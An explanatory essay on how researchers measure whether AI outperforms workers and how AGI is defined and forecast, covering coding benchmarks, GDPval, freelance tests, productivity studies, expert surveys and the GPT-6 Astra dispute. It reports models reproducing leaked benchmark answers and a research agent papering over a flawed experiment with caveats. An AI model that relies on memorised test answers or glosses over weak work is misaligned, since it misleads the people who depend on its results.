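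Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 percent used statistics to check whether a difference between models could be due to chance. Easily available questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will handle harder numbers.

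Many of these benchmarks were not meant to measure job performance, and exact matching is a good way to mark sums. The problem arises when people use the scores to make claims about work. The review leaves out most tests that companies publish themselves, and its experts had to make difficult judgments. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

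### Two coding tests

Programming ought to be one of the easier jobs to test, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and writes a change. The model solves the problem if the changed code passes tests that it hasn't seen.

When releasing new models, AI companies regularly quoted the models' scores as a measure of how well AI could do software engineering on its own. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, which makes it sound as if AI could do four-fifths of a programmer's work.

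OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 cases the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution failed if the function had any other name. In another 26 cases the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

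If no model could pass those 82 problems without prior knowledge of them, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6 percent. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen material about them in training. The projects and their bug fixes are public, and when OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Because faulty tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, nobody could tell from a score of 80.9 percent how well a model would fix a new bug.

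OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of them. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent of all the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation.

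A model that fails every task in a broken 30 percent can score at most 70 percent, so models that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some of the broken tasks. Part of the explanation is lax tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. The SWE-bench Verified audit was less likely to find lax tests because it covered only problems that o3 had often failed.

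### Asking professionals to judge

When a job has no answer key, researchers can ask people who do it to compare two pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used this method for 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

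For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. The best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons with the professionals. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent and tied 14 percent, so experts preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred a professional's.

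This is good evidence that AI can outperform experienced people at tasks of this kind. OpenAI also deserves credit for reporting first results in which a competitor's model came out on top. But the graders may sometimes have recognized the AI's work by its style. Two human graders also agreed only 71 percent of the time, and the rest of the time the winner depended on which expert was judging.

GDPval also leaves out much of everyday work. It has no tasks that require talking to other people or knowing a workplace well, and each request includes everything needed to carry it out. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context, the model they tested did worse. An employee may spend more effort finding out what a client really wants than producing the document.

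AI can still save time on these tasks when its work is worse than an expert's more often than not. Suppose an expert takes *H* hours to do a task and *R* hours to check the AI's attempt, and the attempt is usable with probability *p*. If the expert redoes the task whenever the attempt fails, it takes on average

*R* + (1 − *p*)*H*

hours, which is less than *H* whenever *R* is less than *pH*. With seven hours of work, one hour of checking and a 47.6 percent chance of success, the average falls to about 4.7 hours. The expert saves a third of the time with a model that loses most of its comparisons. This only works if the expert can reliably tell which attempts are usable.

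### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on 240 complete projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects included animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis, and took a professional 28.9 hours on average. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that passed.

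In October 2025, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5 percent. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open, and one made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer pass rates of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the update in July, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1 percent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

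The best automation rate rose sixfold in under a year, but not only because of better models. Brand and Burnham say agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their drafts. Running the old models under the new conditions would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

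The index and GDPval gave very different impressions of AI in the same month.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research and writing | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result in February 2026 | 74% wins or ties | 4% at least as good |

The kind of work probably accounts for much of this difference. The models' success rates on the index don't fall as projects take humans longer, so project length isn't what makes it hard. For the same reason, we can't use METR's time horizons, which come mostly from coding tasks, to work out which freelance projects AI can do.

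The human baseline also differs. On GDPval, two equally good professionals would each beat the other about half the time, apart from ties. On the index, as on ARC-AGI-2, people score 100 percent by design, because a freelancer has already completed each project successfully. A second freelancer would surely fall short on some of them, so human level is below 100 percent by an unknown amount.

Automating the judging would make this test cheaper, but it is hard to do without making the results less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the rate from human judges. In one task, GPT-5.5 was asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its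 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating that kind of software.

Newer models have taken a different test of professional work, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its leaderboard with a pass rate of 45.9 percent on 122 tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. Even the leading model fails more than half of the tasks, though we can't tell from a pass rate alone whether people would do better.

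### Research without a score to improve

AI agents have beaten experts at research tasks with a numerical goal, such as training a small language model faster. Choosing what to investigate and noticing that an approach has failed are harder to score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

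They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. It had internet access but couldn't look up the findings, because they weren't online yet. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as if it were a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours it had dropped its most ambitious aims. When AI reviewers criticized a badly designed experiment, it added caveats to the paper instead of designing a better one. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

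The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Blind review would have avoided that bias, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees and found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

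These results show that the agents didn't reach the standard of a good conference, but not that people would have done better in the same time. The original authors had worked on their questions for months. To compare agents and people fairly, somebody would have to give other researchers the same six days. However, more time might not have helped the agents, since they finished hours early and spent less than half of their model budget.

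### More code, fewer extra products

Studies of people who already use AI at work avoid some of these problems because the work is real. They measure how much people produce with AI, not whether AI outperforms them. But if AI were better at the whole job, we would expect its users to finish much more work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The economists counted *commits*, which are saved changes to a program, and compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers, before and after the change. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

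The effect shrank at every step towards a finished product.

| What the researchers counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| Total use of apps | None |

The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan. The last row comes from four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, the stages of production that still depend on people. They estimate a low *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort (0.25), which means that one can't easily replace the other.

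A simple model shows what this means. Let *A* be the amount of AI work and *H* the amount of human work, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26 percent, because people would still have to do their part. These figures assume equal weights. Other weights would change the figures, but there would still be a limit.

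*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) found more encouraging results at one company, which wanted its developers to double their output. The study counted *pull requests*, the sets of changes that developers submit for others to review. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI.

The researchers found little sign that developers had just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The number of files per pull request stayed the same, and the amount of code that developers changed grew faster than the number of pull requests. Output also rose by only about 9 percent when the company announced the target, which is when a rush to meet it would have started. Developers' gains began when they started using AI, and their output took about nine months to double. Longer working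 hours explain part of the increase.

Some of the extra work may still be less useful than it looks. Bug fixes grew the most, to 2.6 times the earlier number, and the company's data don't distinguish fixes for old mistakes from fixes for new ones made by AI. Developers didn't follow AI-written changes with fixes more often than with new features, which is mild evidence against AI having caused the bugs.

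Somebody also has to check this code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 conversations about proposed changes and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review when AI had written the code. A developer who submits twice as much code with AI could therefore more than double the work of the colleague who reviews it.

### Narrow tests or slow adoption?

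One explanation for the gap between scores and output is that the tests measure only part of the work. Programmers also decide what to build, persuade colleagues and take responsibility when something breaks, so an AI could master everything on a coding test and still leave most of that other work undone. If so, higher scores needn't lead to much more finished work. Brand and Burnham take roughly this view of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on both rise, but say that even very high scores wouldn't mean it could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too neat and self-contained.

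The other explanation is that the abilities are real and the economy has yet to make full use of them. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. They therefore treat tests as an earlier sign of what AI can do than figures on adoption and growth. People who expect the gap to close also point to how quickly models improve.

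Slow adoption can't explain all of the evidence. Agents can attempt freelance projects without any firm reorganizing first, yet Fable 5 failed about 84 percent of them. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the tools they needed but used them badly. These failures come from the AI systems, although the rising automation rates suggest that newer systems will fail less often.

Slow adoption is more plausible for the developers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people took months to get the full benefit, as we would expect if they had to learn new ways of working. But AI companies released better models during those months, so the developers could have improved because of practice, better tools or both.

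An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. A large company could randomly choose which teams get AI, keep some of those teams on one model for a year, and give the others each new model as it comes out. It would count the finished products that customers use and the faults they report.

| Why output lags behind test scores | Teams that keep the same model | Teams that get new models |
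|---|---|---|
| The tests leave out important parts of the work | Output soon stops rising | Test scores rise much faster than output |
| People and firms are slow to adapt | Output keeps rising through the year | Output rises about as much as with the old model |
| Models lack skills that newer ones are gaining | Output soon stops rising | Output rises with each model |

More than one of these could be true. If the teams with new models did better but the teams with the old model also kept improving, both practice and new skills would matter, and the company could estimate how much each contributed. Running every new model on the same freelance projects under the same conditions would also help, since that would show progress on complete pieces of work without waiting for anyone to adopt the models.

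### What a job produces

The experiment's result depends on the company's decision to count products that customers use. The same work by the same developers could make AI look like a huge success if the company counted commits, or a failure if it counted the total use of apps.

Each of these measures leaves something out. A programmer can double the number of commits by saving work more often. Total app use might hardly change even if every app became twice as good, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. Releases are a better measure for a company that sells software, but not for a bank whose programmers maintain an old payment system. The bank might judge its programmers by how rarely payments fail.

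Whether AI is better at a job is an empirical question once employers have specified the output, the required quality and what they will pay. For example, a trial could show that AI keeps a bank's payment system running with fewer failures and at a lower cost than the bank's programmers do. The managers might conclude that AI is better at the job, while the programmers might reply that their job also includes training new colleagues and warning managers against bad projects. A longer trial could measure some of that work too, but only after both sides agree that it is part of the job.

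## How do forecasters turn the claim into one that can be checked?

To be checkable, a forecast question needs an event, a measure that shows whether the event has happened, a judge who applies the measure, and a date. Unlike a bank and its programmers, who can agree on what a job includes and then run a trial, forecasters have to choose their words years before anyone applies them, when nobody knows what the AI systems will be like.

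"AI will soon outperform mathematicians" is hard to check because it doesn't specify a task, a deadline or a standard of success. "AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040" is much easier to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems and pays only for a proof that mathematicians have checked and accepted. People who agree on these terms can still disagree about how likely AI is to succeed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which one quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

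In 2040 we will be able to score both forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if AI solves a problem | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

One result can't show that a probability was correct, but over many questions the better forecasters will have lower averages.

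Even this question is incomplete, because it leaves open how much human help an AI can receive and still count as having solved a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an unreleased model produced the proof, GPT-6 Astra helped verify it, and independent experts still have to examine it. The Clay Institute can decide whether the proof is correct, but somebody else would have to set the limit on human help.

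### One survey, two wordings

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four rounds of a survey of AI researchers on when machines will outperform people at everything. AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates the rounds to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round included two versions of the question.

Some researchers estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would arrive. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when *full automation of labor* would arrive, meaning that every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". With both wordings, respondents in the 2023 survey were told to ignore any advantage that comes just from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member, and to consider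 what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and for any year *y*,

P(full automation by *y*) ≥ P(HLMI by *y*)

The researchers' answers break this rule by decades. The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance.

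| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), in which 352 researchers put HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar". The next two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts collected the answers in the last row in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the answers came from 1,580 researchers and that about 10 percent of those invited responded. The survey's organizers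 think researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

Different researchers answered each question, so none of them need have contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and in 2023, 1,714 researchers answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Random groups this large should have had about the same knowledge of AI and the same hopes for it, so differences between them can't plausibly explain a gap of 69 years. For comparison, researchers who had been to university in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

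The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of a milestone would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half how likely it was within a certain number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to get a combined forecast. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 percent, for example, the combined forecast for that year is 50 percent. The forecast reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 17 years among respondents who named years, and in 34 years among those who named probabilities. Since nobody knows which form produces more accurate forecasts, the published date of 2047 gives both equal weight.

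### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. They say that if the two wordings describe the same event, the gap is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by how a question is presented. They also mention several differences between the two sets of questions.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expected a long war could therefore give a later date for full automation without being inconsistent. This could explain some of the gap, but only a disruption that was both likely and very long could explain most of it.

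Before asking researchers about full automation, AI Impacts also asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had them name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task before giving a date.

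Another possibility is that people associate "occupation" with physical work and "task" with desk work. The occupations people named are some evidence against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom work with their hands, came third with 56.

Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date when machines would actually replace everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that people might expect humans to ban AI from at least one job, or expect someone to keep doing some useful work. Either expectation would delay full automation indefinitely if the term meant that nobody has a job, though the definition excludes such bans.

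The choice of wording affects what the public hears. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more widely than the one for full automation. A journalist could have used the full automation date from the same 2023 survey to write that researchers don't expect AI to outperform humans until the next century. The reanalysis merges the two sets of answers and gets a combined date of 2073. That avoids choosing the more exciting number, but if the two events are the same, 2073 is a compromise between answers that can't both be right, and if they are different, it has no clear meaning.

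Both questions would be hard to settle even if we waited long enough. There is no list of what "every task" includes, and AI Impacts has not named anyone to judge the result. Feasibility is also hard to observe. In its questions about narrower tasks, the 2023 survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, but if no lab tries, nobody sees whether it could have. The narrow questions are still much easier to check. For example, in 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were writing them by 2023.

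### Fixed tests and votes

The forecasting website Metaculus makes its questions about AGI checkable by replacing the concept with a list of tests. For its "weakly general" AI, a single system must:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
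- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder. It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and sound and try to expose it as a machine. It must also do well in every subject of a broad academic exam, solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car with robotic hands.

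In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker version and October 2032 for the stronger one. Language models already do very well on written exams and programming problems, so the model car is probably a major reason for the later date. Someone who cares only about office work could reasonably leave it out, and would then expect AGI sooner based on the same evidence about AI.

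The tests require less judgement than "every task" does, but they still require some. Someone has to decide whether a system passes a Turing test "reliably" and whether a model car is good enough. The Loebner Prize has also stopped running, so a judge would have to decide what kind of contest is equivalent.

The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a vote instead. Its regular panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and asked whether most panelists would come to agree that such a system existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel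 would reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave both of the median expert answers would think that the chance of AGI by 2050 was

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 percent. Their date for an even chance would be later than 2050, so it would be a mistake to compare 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2042.

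Turing thought it would be absurd to settle whether machines think by taking a Gallup poll. The panel's vote improves on such a poll because the institute gives its panelists a definition to apply. But the forecasts are still predictions about what panelists will say, which can differ from what is true. The institute once confused the two. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average expert's answer was 23 percent. The institute at first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and corrected the report after readers objected.

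The forecasters' answer can be very different from the chance that a majority of the panel will choose the scenario. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose it, the answer would be 23 percent and the chance of a majority would be zero. If there were a 23 percent chance that the whole panel would choose it and otherwise nobody would, the answer would still be 23 percent, but the chance of a majority would also be 23 percent.

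| Question | What has to happen | Who decides | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody named | 2042 |
| Full automation of labor | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Nobody named | 2098 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes four harder tests, one of them physical | Metaculus | October 2032 |
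| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | A majority of the panel | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 |

We can't attribute all of these differences to the definitions, because different people made the forecasts at different times. Only AI Impacts assigned its wordings at random, so it provides the best evidence of how wording alone affects forecasts.

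### Levels and totals

Other definitions describe AGI without being tied to a forecast of when it will arrive. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that, under this definition, a system must both be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every step.

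The charter doesn't say how to measure "most". Suppose AI outperformed people in jobs that paid 60 percent of all wages but employed only 40 percent of workers. It would meet the definition only if we counted wages rather than workers. But AI can also change wages. Companies once paid rooms full of people to do calculations, and hardly anyone earns money that way now. If each job's wages fell towards nothing once machines could do it, the remaining human jobs would make up a growing share of total wages, and AI might never outperform people in the jobs that paid most of them. To avoid this, we could fix the value of each job at its wages in a particular year, but we would have to choose the year.

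In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A program can therefore reach a high level at a single task without being general.

| Level | Standard of performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
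| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of that time at the Emerging level of general AI on their scale, and thought that no system had yet reached Competent. The scale is useful because people who disagree about whether a system "is AGI" may agree on its level. It also specifies the human baseline, which includes only adults who have the relevant skill. But Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the test and how many of them a system has to pass. A model that beat the median professional on 70 percent of a list of tasks could be Competent or not, depending on the percentage required.

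In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they specified which abilities to test. They divide thinking into ten abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists use for human intelligence tests, and give each a weight of 10 percent. The abilities include mathematics, reasoning about new problems, speed, and storing long-term memories. They gave GPT-4 a total of 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, and both models scored zero on storing long-term memories.

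The equal weights are a choice, but a system reaches 100 percent only by getting full marks on all ten abilities, whatever the weights are. The weights do matter for statements such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI". If long-term memory counted for half of the total, GPT-5 could not have scored above 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 percent and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. They recommend looking at the separate scores too. People still have to decide what a well-educated adult can do and whether the tests measure each ability well.

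### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

The dispute about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when people use the term "AGI" without choosing one of these definitions. A few days before the model's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as expecting that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

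Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that when journalists asked Brockman whether the company was officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI was not a sharply defined threshold that could be measured mathematically. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did.

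Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). AGI Society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, so Huang has a commercial interest in the announcement, though that doesn't make it false.

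Huang had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI, which he defined modestly as an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app doesn't last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By that definition, AGI existed before Astra, so Astra can't have brought it about. His September announcement therefore either repeats his earlier claim or uses a different definition that he didn't give. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* also notes that the two declarations rested on different grounds.

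The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed with both men. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra impressive but denied that its success on the ARC-AGI puzzles proved AGI, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that after Huang's post, Marcus complained that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate.

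At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing any cases, and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. AGI Society reports that the two men regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. On the day of the launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had completed any of them. Three days later, he thought Astra might be able to complete one or two, according to Diario TI.

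ARC Prize, whose games gave Astra its most famous scores, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than the human baseline, but ARC Prize did not claim that it was AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's results.

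| Definition | What we know about Astra | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's billion-dollar app | He thought earlier systems already qualified | Yes, if he was right about them |
| OpenAI's charter | It completed 41.4% of the workflows in AutomationBench, a test of office work | Unsettled |
| ARC Prize's definition | It learned unfamiliar games very efficiently | Unsettled outside the games |
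| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | One or two, on Marcus's estimate | No |
| HLMI | It can't do physical tasks such as wiring a house | No |

OpenAI could have given better evidence on whether Astra meets the standard in its own charter. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. A high score would not have settled the matter either, because GDPval leaves out much of what people do at work. But the launch ended with a claim about AGI, which made it a natural occasion to publish a GDPval score.

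The two sides mostly agreed about the measurements. Both of Astra's scores were public, and nobody disputed that the score depended on the harness. They disagreed partly about what "AGI" means. If Brockman was right that AGI has no sharp threshold, for instance, no score could have shown that Astra had crossed one.

There were also factual disagreements. Marcus predicted that Astra would struggle with open-ended tasks, and people can check this by giving it such tasks. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, questioned some of OpenAI's numbers. According to Live Science, OpenAI changed Astra's published rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 percent after the launch and then changed it back. Reuel and Hardy suspected the company of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the best score. Such reruns would matter under any definition that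 relies on the company's own tests.

People can share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether it has been met. In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 3.9 percent thought it was impossible. The sample is small, and the results don't show whether the researchers disagreed about what current systems can do or about how wide "a wide range" is. Asking them to name a task that AI would have to master before it counted as AGI would have helped to distinguish these two disagreements.

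### The trouble with precise criteria

Brockman could defend his refusal to name a threshold, because any precise criterion is a substitute for what people care about, and a machine can meet it without having the ability it stands for. For example, anyone can check whether an agent has met Huang's definition by making an app worth a billion dollars. But an agent would pass by making a silly game that became popular for a month, and Huang himself didn't think that such agents could run his company. A system could also pass all four of Metaculus's weaker tests and still be hopeless at most jobs.

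Publishing a criterion can make this worse, because developers then have a reason to aim for it. A company that wanted to bring forward the "first general AI system" could train a robot on thousands of model cars. The robot would then meet the criterion without the general manual dexterity that the test was meant to detect. The question's writers chose a model car because, at the time, they expected that only a robot with such dexterity could build one.

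The reply is that a forecast without criteria can't fail. Blick comments that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling. If Brockman is predicting that people will look back on 2026 as the year of AGI, a critic can't prove him wrong by finding a hundred jobs that Astra can't do, because people might still look back on 2026 that way. Optimists and skeptics can therefore keep disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived without learning anything from new results.

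We can still learn something from a bad criterion when a machine meets it. Now that Astra has overtaken people at ARC Prize's games, ARC Prize is considering how to test for open-ended innovation, which the games do not measure. It describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so when a machine masters one, that shows the gap lay somewhere else. But there may always be another test, and ARC Prize would need to say what result would persuade it that no gap remained.

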